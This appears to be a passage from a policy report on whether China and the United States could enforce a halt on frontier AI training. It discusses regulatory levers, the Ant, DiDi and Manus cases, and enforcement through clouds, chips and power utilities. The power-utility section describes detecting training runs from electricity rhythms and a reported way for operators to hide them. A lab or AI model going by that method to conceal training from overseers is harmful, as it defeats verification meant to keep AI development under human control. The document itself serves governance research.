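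In some companies, the state also holds a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In April 2021, a company owned by state entities, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023, a company controlled by the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. ByteDance has said that its arrangement satisfies licensing rules for news and video and doesn't affect its business outside China. That may be true, and one director can't outvote the other two. But if a state appointee sat on a company's board, it would be awkward for Beijing to claim that it didn't know the company's plans.

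### Ant Group and DiDi

Two cases from before the AI boom show how quickly these levers can work on a powerful company.

Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing. On October 24, Ma gave a speech criticizing financial regulators. Four agencies called Ma and two other executives to an interview on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The exchange's notice cited the interview as a material event that might leave Ant unable to meet the conditions for listing, so the regulators had created the legal ground for the suspension by holding the meeting.

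Regulators had reason to be concerned about Ant. The company arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while carrying little of the risk, and regulators had been preparing tighter rules. But they had approved the listing only weeks before it was stopped. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally made the decision to stop it.

DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. The same newspaper reported, again from unnamed sources, that the CAC had suggested delaying the listing but DiDi had gone ahead anyway. On July 2, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove the DiDi app in a very short notice that accused the company of seriously violating the rules on personal information. A year later, it released its full findings and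 fined DiDi about $1.2 billion. The app returned in January 2023.

People who already had DiDi's app could keep booking rides while the order was in force. Like the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the DiDi order restricted distribution but not the company's internal work. The main difference is that the DiDi order lasted about 18 months and the American one 18 days.

These cases are relevant to a halt because both companies were popular, rich and well connected, yet both complied. They are weaker evidence that the state could stop AI training, because a training run is much easier to hide than a share listing or an app.

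### The Manus order

The more recent Manus case involves an AI company, though not a frontier lab. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the start-up behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company. Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025.

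Chinese officials investigated the sale even though the company had left China. In March 2026, according to press reports based on unnamed sources, they called the two leading co-founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In late April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the acquisition on national security grounds. Article 12 of the foreign investment review measures provides for this remedy, requiring the parties to a forbidden investment to restore the earlier state of affairs.

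Meta did not comply immediately, but *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, relayed reports that Manus's co-founders had held early talks about raising roughly $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back. In August, Manus told its users that it would delete some data generated since the purchase and return to independent operation. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal.

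Beijing was able to enforce the order against an American buyer and a company registered in Singapore. The founders' presence in China presumably helped a great deal. Meta also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because Chinese companies spend heavily on advertising on its platforms. So an AI firm can't reliably escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters, at least while its founders still travel to China.

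But Manus kept adding features while the owners separated, and the order did not slow its technical work. Beijing wanted to keep the company's technology and talent out of American hands, and showed no sign of wanting Manus to develop more slowly.

### Permission to travel and to take American money

The ban on the Manus founders seems to have been part of a wider policy. InternetUA reports that China has extended travel restrictions to researchers and executives at private AI companies, who now need government approval before going abroad. It also says leading developers, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, will reportedly need approval before accepting American investment. Neither requirement appears to come from a published rule, and both accounts seem to come from unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain.

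Individual travel bans have a basis in published law. Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. Requiring a whole group of employees who aren't suspected of anything to get approval to travel abroad is a much broader step.

Travel controls would be useful in a halt because they directly affect the people who decide whether to obey. A Chinese executive who defied an order could, without a trial, lose the right to leave the country, whereas an American executive would risk a fine or, after a trial, prison. Travel controls would also make it harder for a halted lab to send its best researchers to Singapore to continue the work.

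Control over American investment looks less powerful. A Chinese lab that Beijing barred from taking American money could look for funding at home, where there is plenty. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). To cut off a lab's funding, officials would have to discourage domestic investors too. They could probably do so, but it would take months to affect a lab with that much money.

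### Restricting foreign access to Chinese models

Beijing began to consider limits on the models themselves in the summer of 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings from early June to early July between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and the whole account of them comes from three unnamed people.

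Two of the sources said that the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, including models the companies had not yet released. One source said officials had also raised the ideas of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offense and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. According to two of the sources, the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

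In May, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable had already proposed a stricter system that would sort open-source AI into tiers. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China. The top tier would have given officials an express power over releases, much like the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act.

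The rules published on October 16 were milder. In Announcement No. 48, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until November 15. The proposal would ban some exports, including AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code, and require a license for others, such as AI tools that help find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said in an interview carried by Phoenix News (凤凰网, 2026) that one aim was to keep AI under human control.

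Stan reports the thresholds for large models from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The rules would cover a model if any of these applied:

- The developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capability is among the top ten in the world.

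The post adds that the rules would restrict exports of any model trained on "important data", whatever its size, and ban exports of models trained on core data. The computing threshold is the same as in Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill in the US House, which may make it easier for the two governments to agree on which models a joint halt should cover. The top-ten test would be harder to use in an agreement because a model could drop out of the top ten whenever a competitor released a better one.

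The ministry's position on remote use is almost the opposite of the one Lutnick took in June. It says access through an API, an app or a website is not an export of the technology, so foreign customers could keep using even a restricted model. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. Publishing a model's weights would also require a license, but the ministry promises to grant one automatically, almost as soon as the company applies.

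That promise probably makes the rules permissive for now. But the license requirement would be in place, so Beijing could later tighten the rules, or stop Chinese labs from publishing frontier weights altogether, just by changing its policy of granting licenses automatically.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately and has required companies since October 16 to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology to foreigners or come under foreign control, which would cover a sale like that of Manus. It also applies whenever the ministry notifies them that they must register. This last clause resembles an American is-informed letter, but it only requires registration and doesn't by itself forbid the export.

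Officials may nonetheless be treating registration as permission. Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A company wouldn't normally obtain rights just by reporting its plans to a ministry. The post remains the main evidence for this interpretation, and neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters.

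### AI services that China has shut down

Chinese rules have taken AI products off the market since June 2026. New measures on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on July 15. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the personalized agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, on the same day (Ma and Zhang 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, says the rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps.

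The companies may have had other motives. Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment", and an industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the agents had limited commercial prospects. The rule probably made a marginal product too troublesome to keep. The underlying Doubao and Qwen models remained available, and there is no sign that the rule delayed either company in training its next model.

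The CAC has also been running a nationwide campaign against AI misuse. Between April and early July, it dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, some of which had offered models without the required filing, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a second phase, aimed at fake news, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, had removed more than 5.6 million items by early September. No American agency polices AI products on a comparable scale.

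Most of the campaign concerned what chatbots and their users produce, but a small part covered how companies prepare training data. Officials in Zhejiang province told companies to improve the security of the text they train on, and the CAC removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. The CAC also reported that DeepSeek had begun screening data for malicious samples during collection and processing. Regulators who already ask labs how they prepare their data could build on those questions to ask when the next training run begins. They haven't said publicly that they want any lab to postpone one.

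The lack of a recorded halt may just mean that Beijing has never wanted to stop a frontier training run. It has spent years urging Chinese companies to catch up with American labs, and a halt would work against that. It was willing to ban Bitcoin mining, another activity that uses a great deal of computing power, in 2021. Beijing could also have given labs quiet instructions that outsiders never heard about.

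### Comparison with the United States

The Chinese and US governments are closer in speed than their political systems would suggest. The CAC removed DiDi's app four days after the company's listing, and Ant's listing collapsed ten days after Ma's speech, though Manus waited four months for a decision. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after it released its models. Both governments can act within days when they are alarmed and the target is a product the public can see.

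American and Chinese officials differ much more in what they need before they act. An American president needs a statute that plausibly covers the order. Chinese regulators usually cite a law too, but the laws are broad, and the officials who enforce them often write the detailed rules. Chinese regulators can also start with an interview or a phone call and look for a legal basis only if the company resists. In June, American officials reportedly also started with a request, but had to issue an order when Anthropic refused.

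On paper, a Chinese company can challenge an order to suspend business under the Administrative Litigation Law, though the order normally stays in force during the case. National security decisions are harder to challenge because the Data Security Law and the Foreign Investment Law both make the results of their security reviews final. Neither Ant nor DiDi sued its regulators, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A Chinese lab may also hesitate to sue the CAC because it would still need the CAC to accept the filing for its next chatbot.

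This makes a long halt more dependable in China than in the United States. Beijing kept DiDi out of the app stores for a year and a half without a court case, a legislative vote or the renewal of an expiring statute. But the leadership could lift a halt just as easily, and no court or legislature would make it keep its word.

The two systems also differ in how much they publish, though less than they used to. Beijing announced the orders on Ant, DiDi and Manus, usually in a few sentences. It has said little about the travel approvals or the clearance for American capital, and the June meetings became public only because participants spoke to Reuters. Washington has also been secretive about its framework for reviewing new models and about the NSA's request to pause cryptography research.

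Secrecy matters most to a rival government when the halt covers training. When China removes an app, American officials can check the app store. If the CAC privately told DeepSeek to postpone its next pretraining run, the lab would probably obey, but American officials would see only that it had not released a new model for a while.

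## Limits on Beijing's control of its AI firms

There is a strong argument that Beijing can stop any Chinese AI company whenever it likes. No independent court can block an order, the Party has organizations inside companies, and Ant, DiDi and Manus all gave way. Some labs have also moved closer to the state. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field reports from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

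But each of those cases involved a single company. Halting frontier training across the country would require several ministries and many local governments to cooperate, and some of them have reasons not to.

### Ministries and cities with different aims

China's ministries compete for control of AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how the CAC dominated from 2020 to 2022 and then lost ground to the National Development and Reform Commission, which later ordered the Manus sale undone. The Commission signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The order of signatures reflects an agency's rank and affects its budget and its officials' careers. The Commission also promoted a system for assessing how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence. A halt on training would presumably do badly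 in such an assessment.

By 2026, the Commerce Ministry was leading the talks on restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights, although the press was reporting that Beijing was considering restrictions. He suggests that the labs didn't know, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than the reports implied. Reuters' sources placed three of the largest developers at the talks, so the labs may also have known about the plans and preferred not to tell a foreign visitor.

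Cities have more obvious reasons to resist a halt, because they pay AI companies to grow. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes several of these subsidies. In March 2025, Shenzhen gave about 40 firms vouchers for training worth nearly 200 million yuan, or roughly $28 million. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, budgets 250 million yuan a year for similar vouchers, and a development zone in Beijing repays 30% of a company's computing costs. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A halt would hurt local leaders on at least jobs, growth and innovation, so they might warn a lab before an inspection or accept a vague account of how it was using its chips.

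Local officials have cheated in this way before. When Beijing ordered cities to reduce smog in the 2010s, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to improve the readings.

However, Sun expects local competition to strengthen central policy when the signal from Beijing is clear, because each city tries to outdo the others in carrying it out. Officials can also restrict a company they are proud of. In Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. So although the subsidies show that cities would dislike a halt, cities might still comply with one.

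### Regulators who check what chatbots say

Chinese regulators have extensive experience with AI companies, mostly in controlling content. By the end of 2025, the CAC had registered 748 generative AI services. Sun says an application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages, covering training data sources and the model's performance on 31 listed risks. An official can learn from this whether a chatbot will discuss Tiananmen Square, but can't use it to find out if the company started a new training run last week.

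People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" means security and control of information to them. He found that labs treat safety as compliance and that few prioritize the risk of losing control of a model. He expects proposals about that risk to make little progress with Beijing, and thinks cooperation against cyberattacks and biological weapons has better prospects.

Most of the technical expertise is outside the regulators. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing other developers' models. Triolo sees little public evidence that the laboratory has any legal power to demand a company's model before release. It would also have a conflict of interest as an inspector, because it competes with the companies it would inspect.

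In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming*, Hogue-Spears (2026) writes that Beijing could easily close this gap by adding tests of dangerous capabilities to the filing companies already make. That seems right for public releases, but it would do less for training, which the filing doesn't cover. Hogue-Spears also sees "little evidence of a halt" and expects Beijing to keep building stronger models while controlling who gets them.

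The leadership may be paying more attention to AI safety. In his speech at the July conference, Xi called for emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, and Triolo noticed a marked change in the safety discussions since 2025. But even if Xi ordered a halt tomorrow, the CAC would need time to hire or borrow people who could recognize a hidden training run.

### The technology crackdown and its reversal

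The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence of what Beijing can do to its technology companies and of the damage that results. Carnegie argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and relax it when they feel weak. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the government nearly destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

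OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it clear that Chinese labs had fallen behind. China's economy grew only about 3% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In April 2023, the CAC proposed rules that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. Beijing also put off a planned national AI law.

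China was also going through pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis, so the slump should not be blamed mainly on the crackdown. Officials changed course because they wanted growth and better AI, not because the companies forced them to. They could have kept the stricter rules if they had been willing to accept the consequences, so the episode is evidence about Beijing's willingness to restrain its companies more than its power to do so.

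Beijing may now depend on these companies even more. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026, while investment in information services and microchips rose sharply. It says that increase is probably due to large online companies such as Alibaba building data centers. A long halt could make those companies postpone their plans, and the government would have few other sources of growth.

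A narrow halt might require Beijing to give up much less. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence. They want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and existing models can do much of that work. If Chan is right, Beijing could stop the largest training runs and still get most of what it wants from AI for a while. It would mainly give up its hope of catching up with American labs, which would matter less if those labs stopped too.

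### Whether companies obeyed orders about chips

Beijing's orders not to buy certain chips are a useful test of compliance because the companies badly wanted those chips. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips, then restricted the purchases.

In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s after all. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times (2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). That would be less than half of what they had requested, according to Zafar (2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licenses that officials granted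 case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Some of China's richest companies therefore waited for months, asked permission and accepted a ration, which is fairly strong evidence that they obey direct orders. Beijing's decision to relent is evidence that they can also get orders changed, since analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it was meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

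This was an easy test, though, because there was a single seller, the chips had to pass through customs, and a company can't order tens of thousands of them unnoticed. Beijing's record is weaker where orders were harder to enforce. Chan thinks Chinese labs have kept up partly by using smuggled chips and computing power abroad. Smuggling Nvidia chips breaks American law, and the labs that used them may not have disobeyed any Chinese instruction. But Chinese officials either did not know about these chips or chose to ignore them. If they did not know, Beijing doesn't have a full list of the hardware it would need to watch during a halt.

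Beijing also used subsidies to influence which chips companies use. One development zone repays 30% of a company's computing costs, or 40% if the company uses Chinese chips. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Compliance with Beijing's wishes explains only part of that change, because American export controls also pushed companies toward Chinese suppliers.

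### Training on rented chips abroad

Graylin reports that Chinese frontier labs still train largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners outside China. Moonshot has allegedly used some in Southeast Asia. Chinese inspectors have no authority to enter a data center in Malaysia, and the local power company wouldn't cut off its electricity just because Beijing asked.

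This is less of an obstacle if the lab's managers live in China, because the CAC could tell them to cancel the rental. The Manus case shows how much pressure officials can put on founders who are within reach. Beijing would have more difficulty finding out about a run that the managers had decided to hide. It could demand the lab's foreign contracts and payment records, but the lab might rent through an intermediary.

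Washington is better placed to restrict this supply. In November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where cloud companies can rent them to Chinese customers (*Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO*, 2026). Nvidia has also reportedly asked foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). Beijing could therefore credibly say that it needs American help to police its labs' computing abroad, though it weakens that claim by making such computing easier to arrange. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October export proposals include simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers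 overseas.

### Weights that anyone can download

Chinese labs have published the weights of many of their best models, and Chan says developers now download Chinese models from the platform Hugging Face more than American ones. Beijing can't recall those copies, and the October proposals exempt technology that is already public.

Once a model's weights are published, Beijing can't stop people from using the model or training it further to make it better at hacking, because anyone with enough chips can do both. Published weights don't prevent Beijing from stopping a new pretraining run. Even if officials shut Moonshot completely, developers in other countries could go on improving Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

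Beijing hasn't decided how far to restrict future releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi praised open source in his July speech and then called for "security and controllability", and that Chinese policymakers regularly insist on both. The models beyond Beijing's control will be more capable the longer it waits.

### One company or a whole activity

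Stopping one company is much easier than stopping everyone who does the same thing. For example, China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, after several provinces had welcomed the business, much as cities now welcome AI companies. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in the spring to about zero in July, but was back above a fifth by September. Some miners had probably kept mining throughout and hidden their location for a couple of months.

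Large pretraining runs should be easier to stop than mining. Only a few Chinese companies can afford them, and Graylin says the number of models on show at the Shanghai conference has fallen sharply from more than 100 a year earlier. Officials could summon the head of every relevant lab to one meeting. Smaller-scale research is more like mining, because hundreds of companies and universities do it with ordinary amounts of computing power, often starting from published model weights.

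### When the top leadership takes over

Most of these limits depend on how much Beijing's leaders care about an issue. Bartley, who studies the tension between central and local control of Chinese AI, notes that scholars once commonly described China's political system as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which agencies and local governments bargain over policy. That description fits less well as the Party comes to treat AI as a matter of national security. The smog campaign worked much better once Beijing sent its own inspection teams to the provinces and punished local officials. During the pandemic, the government closed businesses and confined people to their homes across the country, which was far harder than idling a few data centers would be.

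The leadership's message currently favors more AI. In January, Xi told officials from across the country that AI was part of an "epoch-making" technological revolution, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). An official quietly told to halt a local lab might reasonably wonder whether Beijing meant it, unless Xi also gave the order publicly.

Even if Xi Jinping gave a halt his personal attention, Beijing could not retrieve published weights or produce trained inspectors overnight, and local officials who fear punishment would have more reason to hide a breach. Even a policy closely tied to Xi can become too damaging to continue. Beijing abandoned its pandemic controls within weeks in late 2022, after protests and severe economic damage.

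### Which claims of inability are plausible

| What Beijing might claim | Is it plausible? | What Beijing could do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It can't make one named lab stop a large training run | No | Summon the managers and inspect the lab |
| It can't stop large runs at all its leading labs | No, at least for a few months | Give every lab the same order and send central inspectors |
| Local governments would ignore the order | Only if the leadership seemed half-hearted | Make the halt part of how it judges local leaders |
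| Its regulators can't tell which models are dangerous | Partly, for now | Set a limit on computing, which requires no such judgment |
| It can't rule out secret training abroad | Yes | Demand foreign contracts and ask Washington to help check them |
| It can't stop all smaller-scale research | Yes | Restrict that research at the leading labs |
| It can't withdraw published weights | Yes | Forbid new releases |

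Beijing might also say that a halt would damage growth too much or leave China permanently behind. Either claim could be true, but both are reasons for refusing a halt that Beijing has the power to order.

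## Enforcing a halt through cloud providers, chip suppliers and power utilities

If a lab ignored an order to stop training, officials could go to its suppliers. A frontier lab depends on cloud providers to run its data centers, chip suppliers for a steady flow of new chips, and power utilities for as much electricity as a large city uses. Each of these companies can stop or slow the lab's work without its consent.

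Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that computing is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centers are easy to detect, owners can deny others the use of their chips, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies make them. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker objected that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. That is a serious objection to using computing to decide which models to regulate, but it matters less once a government has decided to stop a lab's next large training run and needs a way to do it.

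### Who owns the labs' computers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power the leading American labs used at the end of 2025. It converts every type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, common AI chips from 2022.

| Lab | Computing used, in H100 equivalents | Who owns most of it | Some known sites |
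|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Texas |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company | Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google | Indiana and probably Mississippi |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company | Ohio |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent company | Tennessee |

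The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. They are also almost a year old, and OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic's arrangements have changed the most since then. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing the company's stock market prospectus, that Anthropic now rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, reports that Anthropic had contracts for about 15 gigawatts by October 2026. It was using perhaps 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of that capacity probably isn't running yet.

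Anthropic is also leasing data centers for its own use. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) names the owners of some of them as Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves. Their ownership might give a president the foreign interest required to invoke IEEPA.

A government that wanted to cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would have to order a handful of their suppliers to do it. Google, Meta and SpaceX supply their own labs, so the executives ordered to enforce the halt would also be subject to it.

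### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can learn quite a lot about a lab's work without reading its code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that providers could use billing records and basic technical data to work out how much computing a job has used, and probably whether it is large-scale training or inference. A pretraining run keeps many thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference for customers involves many small, separate jobs, and its load rises and falls with demand.

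A cloud provider can't currently check what data a lab is training on, or which model it is running, without access to the lab's code and data. It could therefore enforce a limit on how much computing a lab uses much more easily than a ban on training models to hack. It might also struggle to recognize reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results, because generating those attempts looks a lot like serving customers. Labs do much more of this training now than when Heim and colleagues wrote.

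Cloud providers already suspend customers who don't pay or who break their rules, and can do so within minutes. Closing Anthropic's whole account would also cut off everyone who uses Claude through that provider. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate a complete cut-off could cost it about $127 million a day.

A provider could instead stop only the training job, which customers wouldn't notice. But the lab might then train on the computers it uses to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research, including training. To prevent that switch, the provider would have to keep monitoring the rest of the account or take away enough chips that the lab had none to spare.

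The government would also need to give the order to every provider at the same time. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across several clouds and four families of chips. The company could quickly move customer requests from Amazon to Google. Moving a half-finished training run would probably take longer, because engineers tune a run closely to one type of chip.

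Cloud providers may not be reliable enforcers either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, buy its models and compete with it. A large stake in a lab gives a provider a reason to overlook a breach, and competing with the lab gives it a reason to report one that didn't happen. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export order.

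If the lab is part of the cloud company, there is no outside provider to enforce a halt. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, so Google couldn't avoid them by saying DeepMind isn't a customer. But Google would still be reporting on itself, so a government would need its own inspectors or meters in the data centers to rely on those reports.

American customer-identification rules wouldn't have helped much with a domestic halt. Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained very capable models. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order a year later. Under the rule, officials would have learned about a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but not an American one such as OpenAI. Heim and colleagues recommended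 extending such rules to American customers who use frontier-scale computing.

No law clearly lets a president order a cloud company to stop serving an American lab. The president would have to rely on the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, or on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act if the computers were foreign-owned. Asking the company to suspend the lab voluntarily might work better, because cloud contracts usually let providers suspend customers that break the law, and a company with large government contracts might not want to refuse. But if the halt had no legal basis, the lab could sue its provider for breach of contract.

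### Chip suppliers

Chip companies know who their customers are, but not always where the chips end up. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

The production of advanced AI chips depends on unusually few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt production altogether if they had to. This would require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States.

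The US government could more easily stop Nvidia, an American company, from selling chips to American data centers. Export controls don't cover domestic sales, so the president would again need the Defense Production Act. He could also try to block imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), since most of the chips come from Asia.

Either way, he would have to be careful about whom the ban covered. Barring Nvidia from selling to Anthropic would do very little, because Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from companies that could keep buying them. Barring sales to every cloud company would also hurt businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that most AI computing probably goes to other uses.

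The more serious problem is that a lab cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it already has. A lab that had expected to quadruple its computing power in a year would probably be unable to do a much larger training run, but it could still repeat runs of the current size as often as it liked.

Some researchers want to build chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a license. That would give a government some control over installed machines too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges such controls "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice". Labs already have millions of chips without them, so the controls are more likely to help with a halt in the 2030s than with one next year.

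Congress could also stop the growth of computing by banning new data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would impose an immediate federal moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the announcement from Sanders's office, says the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers benefited from it, and that data centers didn't raise electricity prices or harm communities. It also says more than 100 communities have already passed their own moratoriums and 12 states are considering them.

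The sponsors say the bill would stop expansion, so labs could presumably keep training in their existing data centers. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards, making it harder for American labs to expand abroad instead. A rival could check much of the compliance by satellite, because large construction sites are difficult to hide. But the moratorium would end when the United States met its own domestic goals, regardless of what China was doing, so it would be awkward to use in a bargain.

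### What a power company can see and switch off

An ordinary electricity meter shows only how much power a data center uses, but a faster one could also indicate whether the site is training AI. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for this rhythm in readings taken at least twice a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

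Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding a run worked. An operator who greatly varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, hiding a run this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing to get equally good results. No one has tried the detection method at a real data center, so these figures can't be relied on yet. But a meter like this could be very useful for checking Google, Meta and SpaceX, since it doesn't require anyone to trust the operator.

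Cutting the power is the least selective method. A utility can disconnect a large site within minutes, but this would stop all the computing there, not just training. If several companies shared the site, they would all lose power. Anthropic appears to be the only or main user of Amazon's campus in Indiana, so cutting the power there would mostly affect Anthropic and its customers.

### Federal and state powers over electricity

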